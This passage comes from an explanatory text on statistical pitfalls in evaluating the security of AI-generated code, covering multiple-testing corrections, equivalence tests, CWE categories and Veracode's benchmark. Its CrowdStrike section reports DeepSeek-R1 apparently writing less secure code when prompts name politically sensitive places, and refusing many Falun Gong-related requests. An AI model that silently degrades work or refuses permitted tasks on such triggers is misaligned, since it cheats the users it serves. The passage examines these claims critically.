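A non-significant result sometimes supports the conclusion that two models perform almost equally. Siddeeq and colleagues tested models on 185 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each solved two tasks that the other missed, and they had the same result on the other 181. The interval for the difference in the share of tasks solved is about −2 to +2 percentage points, which rules out any gap that most users would care about. The researchers also found that a prompt asking for secure code did not consistently reduce analyser warnings, but they say this does not establish that security failed to improve.

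To claim that two models are about equally secure, a researcher should first decide how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This takes more data than finding a difference of the same size. If two models have the same true rate, near 50%, showing that they are within 5 points of each other with 80% power takes about 1,700 independent tasks per model.

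### Two user studies with different conclusions

Studies of people who program with AI help have the same problems and smaller samples. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and had 14 others work without it. They concluded that people with the assistant "wrote significantly less secure code". In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) analysed programs by 58 students, about half of whom had a Codex assistant, and concluded that the effect on security was small.

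Perry and colleagues set five tasks and, for each, fitted a regression that controlled for experience, student status and security training. The odds ratios below are calculated from their published coefficients. A value below 1 means that people with the assistant were less likely to write a secure answer than people without it.

| Task | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text (Python) | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.69 | 0.018 |
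| Signing a message (Python) | 0.13 | 0.01 to 2.3 | 0.17 |
| Restricting file access (Python) | 0.58 | 0.09 to 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Adding to a database (JavaScript) | 0.41 | 0.08 to 2.0 | 0.28 |
| Formatting a number (C) | 2.6 | 0.50 to 14 | 0.25 |
| All tasks together | 0.53 | 0.28 to 1.02 | 0.056 |

Four of the five estimates are in the direction of harm, but only the encryption result has a p-value below 0.05, and it is not significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. The combined estimate is just short of significance. If its standard error treats each person's five answers as independent, its confidence interval is also too narrow.

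The paper also reports significant differences in comparisons without the regression. In the database task, for example, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 1 of the 14 without it. The paper's chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.041, but that test is unreliable when the expected number of cases in a group is below five, and here it was 3.9 in the smaller group. Fisher's exact test gives 0.07. With groups of 33 and 14, a single task has 80% power only for gaps of about 40 percentage points or more.

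Sandoval and colleagues set one larger assignment, which was to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. They used a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than the alternative's. The null hypothesis is that the assistant raises the bug rate by more than a chosen margin, here 10%. Unlike a non-significant difference, rejecting this hypothesis is positive evidence that any harm is small.

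The conclusion still depends on the measure of harm. One of the two measures was bugs per line, and students with the assistant wrote 13% more lines on average. If their bug rate per line were 10% higher, at the edge of the margin, their average program would contain about 25% more bugs. Only 58 of the 105 students who signed up handed in code that could be analysed, so the random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike.

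The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sandoval and colleagues tested only C, and the one C task in Perry's study also showed no harm, though its interval is too wide to rule harm out. Perry and colleagues note this similarity. Neither study tested whether the assistant's effect differs between languages, which would take many more participants than testing for the effect itself.

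Pairing can help here too, if each person works both with and without the assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) used this design with 44 professional developers, so differences in skill between people largely cancelled out. Copilot helped them write working code, especially for harder tasks, but gave them only limited help with using security functions correctly.

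## Testing many models, weaknesses and prompts at once

The usual 5% threshold limits the risk of a false finding in a single test, but one results table can contain hundreds of tests. For example, a study with five models, ten weakness types, two languages and three prompts can compare ten pairs of models in 60 combinations of weakness, language and prompt, which makes 600 tests. If all the models were equally secure, about 30 of these tests would still come out significant.

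For m independent tests with no true differences, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95ᵐ.

Comparing every pair of models takes 6 tests for four models and 21 for seven. If the models are equally secure and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26% for 6 independent tests and 66% for 21. Pairwise tests are not fully independent, because each model appears in several pairs. If the models' measured rates have independent errors of the same size, the chance is about 20% for four models and 44% for seven.

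### Three corrections, step by step

A *family of tests* is the group of tests over which a study controls false findings. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. The *false discovery rate* is the share of findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the study.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a new prompt changes the vulnerability rates of six models. The table lists invented p-values from smallest to largest, with the threshold each correction sets.

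| Model | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, the prompt has a significant effect on five models, A to E.

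*Bonferroni's* method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.0083, as the threshold for each test. Only A passes. The method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other, because six risks of 0.83% add up to no more than 5%.

*Holm's* method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first failure. A and B pass, and C fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's method and always finds at least as many significant results.

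The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method sets the threshold for each p-value at 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by 6. The largest p-value that meets its own threshold, here D's, counts as a finding, and so does everything before it in the list. This includes C, although C misses its own threshold. The method limits the false discovery rate to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. That limit applies to the list as a whole, so it doesn't mean that C has only a 5% chance of being false.

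The choice between Bonferroni and Holm matters for the four repair models that Shah and Sharma compared. The gap between the 14B and 7B versions of Qwen has a p-value of 0.0118, the fourth smallest among the six pairs of models. That is below Holm's threshold of 0.0167 but above Bonferroni's 0.0083. Shah and Sharma say they report Holm-adjusted values, but the printed values are uncorrected.

### Defining the family

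Tests belong in one family if any of them could support the same conclusion. For example, a test of any one prompt could support the conclusion that some prompts make code less secure, so the tests of all the prompts belong in one family. Separate questions with separate conclusions can have separate families.

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, took the second approach. They studied models that repeatedly repair configuration files for cloud services, and counted how often a repair caused a previously passing security check to fail. They corrected separately for each research question, with six tests on one and four on each of two others. One p-value was 0.045, above the threshold of 0.0125 for its family of four. A single family of all 14 tests would have had a threshold of 0.0036. Both choices are defensible, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the p-values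 can group the tests so that a favoured result passes.

One overall test can sometimes answer the main question. *SecDrift* compared prompts that mention eight industries, from banking to nuclear power, with the same neutral prompts. A test of whether the eight differ at all gives a p-value of 0.90. The eight separate comparisons with the neutral prompts also show no significant difference, with a smallest p-value of 0.12 even before correction for multiple testing.

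### CrowdStrike's trigger words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) involves a much larger family of tests. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether politically sensitive words make DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, write less secure code. It added phrases such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the model's standing instruction. It combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the instruction and collected five outputs for each combination, or 30,250 responses per model. A language model judged the responses.

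In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instruction had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name a test or a correction for multiple comparisons.

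The published list has 13 named organisations, 11 general settings and 8 political or geographic phrases. Pairing each general setting (or none) with each phrase (or none) gives 12 × 9 = 108 versions, and adding the named organisations gives exactly 121. The plain instruction, with neither a setting nor a phrase, is therefore probably one of the 121, which leaves 120 versions to compare with it.

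Each version has 250 outputs, and 27.2% is exactly 68 of them. If the baseline also has 250 outputs, the p-value is about 0.03, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0004 for 120 tests. Even if CrowdStrike knew the baseline rate exactly, the p-value would be about 0.001, which is still above the threshold. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, a p-value of 0.03 would be significant only if at least 72 of the 120 p-values were that small. If all 120 phrases were harmless and outputs were independent, the highest rate among them would typically be about 25%, not far below 27.2%.

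Clustering by task could raise or lower the p-value. DeepSeek-R1 received the same 50 tasks with and without the phrase, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel. If these differences cause 60% of the variance between outputs and random decoding causes the rest, the standard error of the 8.2-point rise falls from 3.8 to 2.4 points and the p-value falls to about 0.0006, just above the Bonferroni threshold. The p-value would fall below the threshold if difficulty caused a larger share of the variance.

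But the effect of a particular wording may also vary from task to task, as it did in the experiments by Sternfeld and colleagues. Repeating one prompt five times does not average out this variation. If it causes 20% of the variance and task difficulty causes 40%, the standard error is 4.5 points and the p-value is about 0.07. CrowdStrike's published figures do not establish that this phrase makes the code less secure. The company could settle the question by calculating the difference for each of the 50 tasks and estimating the standard error from the spread of those differences.

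In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out a particularly bad result, because the company gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. Publishing all 121 rates would show whether it had.

Earlier figures from CrowdStrike include a larger effect. The Decoder gives a baseline of about 23%, and Tom's Hardware gives 42.1% for projects linked to the Islamic State. But DeepSeek refused 61% of those requests. If this test also had 250 requests per version, only about 98 outputs remained, and the p-value is about 0.0004, roughly the Bonferroni threshold. DeepSeek may also have accepted different tasks from those it refused, which would distort the comparison.

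The refusals themselves are too frequent to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests that mentioned the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

CrowdStrike's design also allows a better test of the political effect. If the 121 versions break down as above, each political phrase appears in 12 settings and so in 3,000 requests. CrowdStrike could compare all the requests that mention Tibet with all those that mention the USA. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple testing, and averaging over 12 settings makes the result depend less on one wording. The comparison also wouldn't have to assume that irrelevant words have no effect, which Sternfeld's one-character changes contradict. The judge would need more checking too. CrowdStrike compared the judge's verdicts with a person's on only 85 outputs, which is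 fewer than one per version and far too few to show whether the judge's errors depend on the phrase.

### When the correction is right and the standard error is wrong

*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* corrects for multiple tests. It compares seven ways of training a code model on secure examples, each of which trains only a small number of parameters. Comparing every pair of methods takes 21 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/21, or 0.0024. With the largest model, CodeGen2 16B, the best method was prompt-tuning, which puts trained values in front of the prompt. Of its 486 outputs, 393 compiled and passed the security check. The paper reports that prompt-tuning was significantly better than every other method after correction.

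The published counts contradict this. Prefix-tuning, a related method, had 385 successes, a difference with a p-value of about 0.5. The next method had 376, with a p-value of about 0.2. Of the six comparisons, only the one with SVEN, which had 352 successes, comes close to the corrected threshold.

These p-values were calculated as if the 486 outputs were independent, but the outputs come from 81 prompts, each run at six temperatures. The paper says 81 prompts give rates that are stable to within ±5%. For 81 independent outputs, the margin can be as large as ±11 points, and a margin of ±5 points at a rate near 50% takes about 384 independent outputs. The claim therefore holds only if most of the repeated outputs add new information. If outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, the 486 outputs provide as much information as about 122 independent ones, and the margin is about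 ±9 points.

Bonferroni's method cannot compensate for this, because it assumes that each p-value is correct. If the true standard error of a difference were twice the one used in the test, comparing two equally good methods would give a p-value below the 0.0024 threshold about 13% of the time, roughly 50 times as often as intended. Across 21 such pairs, that would produce nearly three false findings on average.

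Prompt-tuning had the highest overall rate on seven of the eight models, and prefix-tuning had the highest on the eighth. This is better evidence for prompt-tuning, and it suggests that both methods rank near the top, at least on these 81 prompts.

The fine-tuning paper also reports a *post-hoc power analysis*, a calculation of power made after the experiment. The usual version assumes that the observed difference is the true one, so its result depends only on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 10%. Low power calculated this way cannot explain a non-significant result, because it only restates the p-value.

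The fine-tuning researchers instead calculated power for effects of chosen sizes, which isn't circular, but they report 82% power for a "medium" effect, a gap of about 25 percentage points when rates are near 50%. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 486 independent outputs per method would give almost 100% power, and 81 would give 89%. A confidence interval for the difference is more useful than these power figures. Even if all outputs were independent, the interval for prompt-tuning's lead over prefix-tuning would run from −3 to +7 points.

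### Why the winner looks better than it is

The highest score in a table usually overstates the winner's true performance, because models reach the top partly through luck. Suppose ten models all write secure code 60% of the time, and a researcher tests each on its own set of 100 independent tasks. On average, the highest score will be about 67.5% and the lowest about 52.5%. If the researcher retests the top scorer on new tasks, its expected score is 60%.

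The fine-tuning paper's headline secure rate, 87.65% (71 of 81 outputs), is the highest of 384 results for different models, methods and temperatures. The usual 95% interval is 79% to 93%, which does not account for choosing the highest of 384 results.

The paper translates the figure into about 203,700 fewer vulnerable programs per million. That estimate compares prompt-tuning at its best temperature with the untrained model's average over all six temperatures. At the same temperature, the untrained model scored 80.2%, or about 65 of 81, so the gain is six programs. The estimate also treats programs that fail to compile as vulnerable.

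A ranking also needs a measure of uncertainty, which can be computed from the corrected pairwise tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. The table gives these ranks for Shah and Sharma's bug-repair results.

| Model | Bugs fixed, of 130 | Rank by score | Possible ranks (Holm) | Possible ranks (Bonferroni) |
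|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 52 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 42 | 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40 | 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The weakest model is clear from the data, but the strongest is not. Researchers can also bootstrap the tasks and report how often each model ranks first. This makes the uncertainty easy to see but can understate it when models are nearly equal.

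The differences behind a ranking can be no larger than chance would produce. In SecDrift, the flag rate across eight industries ranged from 9.4% for emergency services to 13.5% for nuclear power, a spread of about 4 percentage points. If outputs were independent, eight equally secure industries would typically show a spread of about 6 points by chance. SecDrift warns against reading the order as a safety ranking.

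### Choices made after seeing the results

Corrections cover only the tests that researchers count, which may leave out other analyses they tried. With three analysers, two denominators and two rules for broken code, there are 12 ways to test one difference. If the 12 results were independent, the chance that at least one would be falsely significant is 46%. The chance is lower in practice because the analyses share the same outputs, but it is still above 5%. This can happen without cheating, since a researcher may see a surprising result, find a good reason to change the filter, and never ask whether they would have changed it if the result had been different.

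In the fine-tuning study, the choice of temperature alone could have changed the conclusion. Prompt-tuning had the highest rate of all the methods on all eight models at temperature 1, but it did worse than the untrained model on six of them at temperature 0.

The choice of statistical test can matter just as much. In *SecDrift*, analysers flagged 14.0% of outputs for neutral prompts and 11.4% for industry prompts. Fisher's exact test, which ignores which task each output came from, gives a p-value of 0.24. A test that compares outputs only within the same task gives 0.044, and a regression that allows for differences between tasks and models finds a clear reduction in the odds to 0.38 times the baseline (interval 0.28 to 0.51). A researcher could have published only the test that gave the result they wanted. *SecDrift* reports all three and attributes the disagreement to two of its nine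 tasks, where the rate fell.

Agyekum and Santos show how much a counting rule can affect results. A single security check may apply to several parts of a configuration, such as two storage areas. Their "standard" rule counts a repair as harmful if the check passed for at least one part before and fails for at least one part afterwards. A check that passes for one storage area and fails for the other therefore counts as newly broken even if nothing changes. Their "strict" rule requires the check to pass for every part before and fail for every part afterwards, so it misses a repair that removes encryption from only one of the two storage areas.

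| | Standard rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair sequences with a newly broken check | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Mistral with retrieved documentation | 33–41% | 0% |
| Gemini with retrieved documentation | 2–5% | 0% |
| Most affected type of check | Access control | Networking |

Under the standard rule, the odds of a newly broken check were 17 times as high for Mistral as for Gemini, but under the strict rule neither model had any newly broken checks. Agyekum and Santos published both sets of results, so readers can see that the gap depends on the rule. If they had used only the standard rule, their paper would have reported a large difference between the models.

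Composite scores add further choices about how to scale and weight each measure. Shah and Sharma combined correctness, maintainability, security and speed into one index. In an early version, they rescaled speed so that the slowest model scored 0 and the fastest 1, and the model that fixed the fewest bugs came first. They then changed the scaling, with good reason, because the old one gave speed far more influence than the other measures. But researchers are more likely to look for such a fault when the ranking seems wrong than when it seems right. Even with the new scaling, the model that fixed the fewest bugs still comes first if correctness gets a weight of only 20%.

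### Fixing the choices in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a study of generated code, the plan would name the tasks, prompts, models, number of outputs, analyser versions, rules for excluding code, main measure, statistical test and family of tests. Researchers can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones were planned.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) fixed part of such a plan in advance. Two AI coding tools each built web applications from 100 written specifications, once with and once without a paragraph of security requirements, for a total of 400 applications. Before generating any code, Andročec froze the specifications with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. If a researcher publishes the hash in advance, others can later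 confirm that nobody replaced inconvenient tasks.

Even when the tasks are fixed, researchers can still choose how to measure the results. The security paragraph cut the number of findings per application by about a third (ratio 0.65, interval 0.60 to 0.71). But applications built with it used about twice as many outside packages and had more high-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages. The number of such warnings per package did not rise, and high-severity findings in the newly written code fell by nearly half. Andročec reports both effects, but depending on the main measure, the same experiment could support the headline that security prompts help or that they add serious risks.

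The choice of package scanners also affects the severity figures. The Python scanner does not rate the severity of its warnings, so none of its 676 warnings could count as high-severity. The JavaScript scanner does, and 542 of its warnings were high-severity.

### Should exploratory studies correct?

Some researchers argue against correcting for multiple tests in exploratory studies. A stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss, and in security a missed effect may be worse than a false alarm that someone later rules out. The correction also seems to penalize thoroughness, because a team that tests 120 phrases faces a stricter threshold than each of 120 teams that test one phrase. And since almost any change to a prompt probably has some effect, it may seem pointless to guard against the possibility that none of them do.

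These are good reasons not to discard every result that misses Bonferroni's threshold, but they do not justify presenting the largest of 120 differences as if it were the only one tested. An exploratory study can publish all its comparisons, use the Benjamini-Hochberg method to choose which to pursue, and describe the chosen ones as leads. A second study can then test only those leads on new tasks. With five leads, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, instead of 0.0004 for all 120 comparisons.

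To keep 80% power to detect the same difference, a study that corrects for 120 tests needs only about 2.4 times as many independent outputs per condition as a study that makes a single test.

Andročec's work shows why the second step matters. In an earlier study of 12 programs, the versions written with security requirements had no high-severity issues. In the 400 applications, the versions written with the same requirements had more high-severity findings in total, because of the added packages. In CrowdStrike's follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for Uyghurs and, for comparison, one for a football fan club. CrowdStrike describes the flaws in the first as far more serious but gives no counts for the second, so the follow-up cannot confirm the original effect.

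## How the choice of weakness categories changes the result

A model's vulnerability rate is an average over different kinds of fault, and models avoid some kinds far more reliably than others. In Veracode's tests, models write safe database queries more than 80% of the time but pass fewer than one in five tasks on cross-site scripting, a fault that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. Changing the mix of tasks can therefore move the average by tens of percentage points even if the models stay the same.

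### Levels of the CWE catalogue

MITRE arranges the weaknesses in its catalogue at four main levels, from broadest to narrowest: *pillars*, *classes*, *bases* and *variants*. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), for example, is a base. It belongs to the class for injection in general (CWE-74), which belongs to the pillar for improper neutralisation (CWE-707). One of its variants (CWE-80) covers the simplest form, in which a program lets HTML tags through.

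MITRE advises people to file a fault under the most specific CWE entry that describes its root cause, usually a base or a variant. It also marks each entry as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for this purpose. It discourages using CWE-74, for instance, because a more specific entry nearly always fits.

Benchmarks do not always follow this advice. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on three Python benchmarks. One of them, SecCodePLT, has separate groups of tasks for CWE-74 and for five of its descendants, so a single command injection flaw could belong to three groups. Another task in the study asks for a function that parses XML and targets improper input validation (CWE-20), a category MITRE also discourages using. The most likely flaw in such a function is that it lets the document load external files, which has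 its own number (CWE-611). If a study requires an exact match, a correct report of CWE-611 counts as a miss.

The analysers' own labels can be wrong too. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) used the pattern-matching tool OpenGrep to check code that ChatGPT wrote in real conversations. One of the tool's rules for SQL injection is labelled CWE-915, which is about attackers changing an object's attributes. All the SQL injection findings in PHP came from this rule, so a search for CWE-89, the category for SQL injection, would have returned none of them.

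### The Top 25 and the OWASP Top 10

Many studies choose their weakness types from two well-known lists. One is the CWE Top 25, which MITRE compiles from publicly reported vulnerabilities in released products. MITRE counts how often each weakness type appears in a recent period and averages the severity of those reports. It then rescales both figures to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them, so a type ranks high only if it is both common and severe.

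OWASP, a non-profit for software security, builds its Top 10 partly from data contributed by companies that test software. It looks at the share of applications with at least one instance of each weakness. For the 2021 edition, it chose eight categories from these data and two from a survey of practitioners. The 2021 categories are broad. "Injection" covers 33 CWE entries, including cross-site scripting, which was a separate category in 2017.

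Neither list measures how likely a model is to write a fault in code where that fault is possible. SQL injection could rank high because programmers handle databases badly or because so many programs use databases. The Top 25 also leaves out faults that developers catch before release, and many of its entries are memory errors that ordinary Python code cannot contain. Generated code also has faults that were rare before. In the WildCode conversations, ChatGPT used 1,984 different Python modules, of which 285 did not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names, but a ranking based on past reports gives this fault little weight.

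The lists are a poor guide to what models get wrong, though they are still a reasonable guide to which faults matter in released software. Yan and colleagues pooled each model's ten most frequent weakness types on SecCodePLT and got 11 types, 6 of them outside the 2024 Top 25. They conclude that models are equally inclined to write common and less common vulnerabilities. But the benchmark's designers decided how many tasks target each type, so the counts partly reflect that decision.

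### Counting only the targeted weakness

Yan and colleagues report two rates for the same outputs. The first counts an output only if CodeQL finds the weakness that the task targets, and the second counts it if CodeQL finds anything. The table gives the averages for the eight models.

| Benchmark | Target weakness only | Any finding | Flagged outputs without the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | 8.5% | 13.2% | 36% |
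| SecurityEval | 20.7% | 33.4% | 38% |
| CyberSecEval | 17.6% | 37.0% | 52% |

On CyberSecEval, the rate more than doubles, and over half of the flagged outputs do not contain the target weakness at all.

The models' ranking also changes. On SecCodePLT, StarCoder2 has the lowest target rate of the eight models, at 4.0%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 has 9.8%. When every finding counts, StarCoder2 falls to fifth place with 12.8%, and Llama 3.2 has 11.5%. StarCoder2 no longer has a large lead over Llama 3.2, although the new gap between them is small enough to be chance.

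The choice of categories also affects whether a method appears to work. Yan and colleagues had each model list five likely vulnerabilities before writing the code. These hints lowered the average target rate on all three benchmarks, by 1.1 to 2.8 points. The rate for any finding fell by 3.4 points on SecCodePLT but rose on the other two. For SecurityEval, the paper reports an average rise of 9.4 points, but that figure is the sum of the eight models' changes, and their mean is 1.2 points. The individual changes included a rise of 17.4 points for GPT-3.5 and a fall of 17.3 points for GPT-4o.

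A target-only rate is easier to check, and every task gives the model an opportunity to introduce the target weakness. Counting all weaknesses is closer to what a user cares about, but it includes false alarms from every rule and depends more on which weaknesses the analyser covers. Coverage also affects target-only rates. Yan and colleagues removed 274 SecCodePLT tasks because CodeQL had no rules for their target weaknesses. If they had kept those tasks, every one would have counted as free of its target weakness.

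### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode's reports are a useful case because the company has published its test design and the results for each weakness type. According to Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), the test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weakness types and four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). Each task is a single function with a gap and a comment describing the missing code. Veracode's own static analyser checks the result for only the weakness the task targets.

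The four types are SQL injection (CWE-89), cross-site scripting (CWE-80), log injection (CWE-117) and weak cryptographic algorithms (CWE-327). In log injection, unfiltered user input reaches a log file, where it can forge entries. Veracode says it chose these types because they belong to important classes in the OWASP Top 10, its analyser detects them accurately, and each task can be solved securely or insecurely. It left out file path manipulation because a model cannot know which paths are legitimate in a given application.

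That last reason also applies to two of the types it kept. Veracode explains that the models do badly on cross-site scripting and log injection because a single function does not show which variables hold untrusted data. For SQL injection and cryptography, the secure version is right whatever the data. So half of the tasks test whether a model picks the safe pattern, while the other half largely test whether it sanitizes data that may not need it.

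The pass rates below come from the 2025 report, Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October 2026 rates are Veracode's figures as quoted by Vonk (2026) in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

| | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
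| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12.0% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| **Average of the four types** | 47.9% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| **Published overall rate** | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The overall pass rate of 55% combines weakness types with pass rates of about 85% and types with rates of about 14%. No single type is near 55%, and the overall rate would have been much higher if Veracode had chosen three easy types and one hard one.

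The mix of task types may also explain why so many models have similar scores. A model that passes every SQL and cryptography task and fails all the others scores exactly 50%. To score much higher, a model has to pass tasks of the two hard types. In July 2026, six of the 11 models on Veracode's leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%.

The published overall rates are also too high to match the table. With 20 tasks per type, the overall rate should equal the average of the four types, but it is about 7 points higher in 2025 and 12 points higher in October 2026. Veracode does not analyse code that fails to compile, so the easy types could make up a larger share of the analysed code. But they would have to make up 60% of it to produce the 55% overall rate in 2025, and by July 2026 nearly all the code compiled. The breakdown by model size has the same problem. In July, large, medium and small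 models averaged 53%, 51% and 51%, which cannot combine to 56% unless many models belong to no size class.

Vonk noticed the discrepancy in the October results and found that 62% is the average of the 18 models' scores. If those models took the same balanced set of tasks and their code compiled, then even with perfect scores on SQL injection and cryptography, they would need to pass 24% of the tasks for the other two weakness types to average 62% overall. The published pass rates for those other two types average 15%, so the breakdown probably covers a different set of models from the headline figure, perhaps every model since the programme began.

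If the October breakdown by weakness type includes more than a hundred older models, the newest models could have improved a lot on every type without changing the figures much. The results may therefore not support the conclusion people draw from them, that models improved on cross-site scripting and hardly at all on other types. Vonk also points out that the July average covered 11 models and the October average 18, so part of the rise from 56% to 62% may come from the choice of models.

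The top score in Veracode (2026) is only one percentage point higher than the 72% that Veracode's October 2025 update reported for GPT-5 Mini. With 80 tasks, that difference is less than one task. Veracode (2026) nevertheless announced the new score, 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, as a record and gave the previous high as 68%.

### Weighting the types

An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type:

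R = Σ w_c p_c.

Here p_c is the rate for weakness type c, w_c is that type's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A study that divides vulnerable outputs by all outputs implicitly weights each type by its share of the outputs.

The October pass rates average 50% when the four weakness types are weighted equally. The average is 72% if SQL injection and cryptography each get 40% of the weight and the other two types get 10% each, and 29% if those weights are swapped. The mix of languages also affects the result, since Java's pass rate was 31% and those of the other three languages were between 57% and 64%.

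Weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that two models have these failure rates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 10% | 30% |
| Cross-site scripting | 80% | 50% |
| **Equal weights** | 45% | 40% |
| **80% SQL injection, 20% cross-site scripting** | 24% | 34% |

Model B is safer if the two weakness types have equal weights, and Model A is safer if four-fifths of the work involves databases. Each result is correct for its weights. The models tie when SQL injection has a weight of 60%, so a reader who knows roughly what a team builds can tell which model suits it. A model with the lower failure rate for both types would be safer with any weights.

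A model that is better on every weakness type is sure to score better overall only if both models get the same weights. If a study drops broken programs, each model is left with its own mix of types, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, and the better model can still look worse overall. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*.

Reweighting does not create information about types with few tasks. For independent outputs, the variance of the weighted rate is

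Var(R) = Σ w_c² p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c,

where n_c is the number of outputs of type c. With 20 tasks per type, as in Veracode's test, Model A's lead of 10 points under the 80/20 weights has a standard error of about 10 points. Model B's lead of 5 points under equal weights has one of about 9. The benchmark would be too small to establish either lead.

### Outputs, findings and lines

A study also has to choose whether to report the share of outputs with at least one finding, the number of findings, or the number of findings per thousand lines. An invented example with 100 outputs per model shows that these measures can give conflicting results.

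| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a finding | 30 | 15 |
| Findings in each of those outputs | 1 | 4 |
| Average length of an output | 20 lines | 60 lines |
| **Share of outputs flagged** | 30% | 15% |
| **Findings per 100 outputs** | 30 | 60 |
| **Findings per 1,000 lines** | 15 | 10 |

Model F is safer by the share of outputs with findings and by the number of findings per line, while Model E is safer by the total number of findings. The share of outputs shows how often a request goes wrong. The total better reflects how much work it would take to repair the code, although one correction may remove several findings. The rate per line helps when comparing programs of very different sizes, but a model can lower it by writing longer code with the same faults.

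*WildCode Revisited* does not make clear whether it is counting snippets or conversations. OpenGrep reported 1,807 uses of risky memory functions in C and C++ code, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that 581 snippets, or 14.85% of programs, had at least one. But 581 is 14.85% of the 3,911 conversations, not of the 7,526 snippets. A note in the paper suggests that the tables count conversations, in which case the percentage is correct but should be described as a share of conversations rather than programs. If the 581 are snippets, the rate is 7.7%.

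The same findings amount to 24 per 100 snippets, or about 5.5 per 1,000 lines. None of these figures can be compared with a benchmark's vulnerability rate, which is usually based on one output per task. A conversation contains about two C or C++ snippets on average, often successive versions of one program, so it has more than one chance to be flagged.

The paper's results for SQL injection have a similar problem. The paper examined 970 conversations with SQL code and found 61 that broke a rule, which is 6.3%, but it gives the rate as 3.93%.

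### Severity

Counting findings treats them all as equally bad. Of the 1,807 findings in C and C++, 19 are calls to `gets`, which cannot be made safe because it reads input of any length into a fixed-size buffer. Another 263 are calls to `memset`, which fills a block of memory with a value. The rule for `memset` falls under CWE-14, which covers compilers removing code meant to wipe secrets, but most programs that call `memset` have no secrets to wipe. Counting findings still gives `memset` about 14 times the weight of `gets`.

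Severity weights can correct this. If s_c is the severity of weakness type c, the average harm is Σ w_c s_c p_c, where p_c is now the failure rate. The usual source for s_c is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it can do.

CVSS describes a vulnerability in a particular product, but a benchmark output is not part of any product. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) rates cross-site scripting as high in severity and critical in priority. That rating is reasonable for a public website where strangers can enter text, but less clearly so for a standalone function whose input may come from the programmer.

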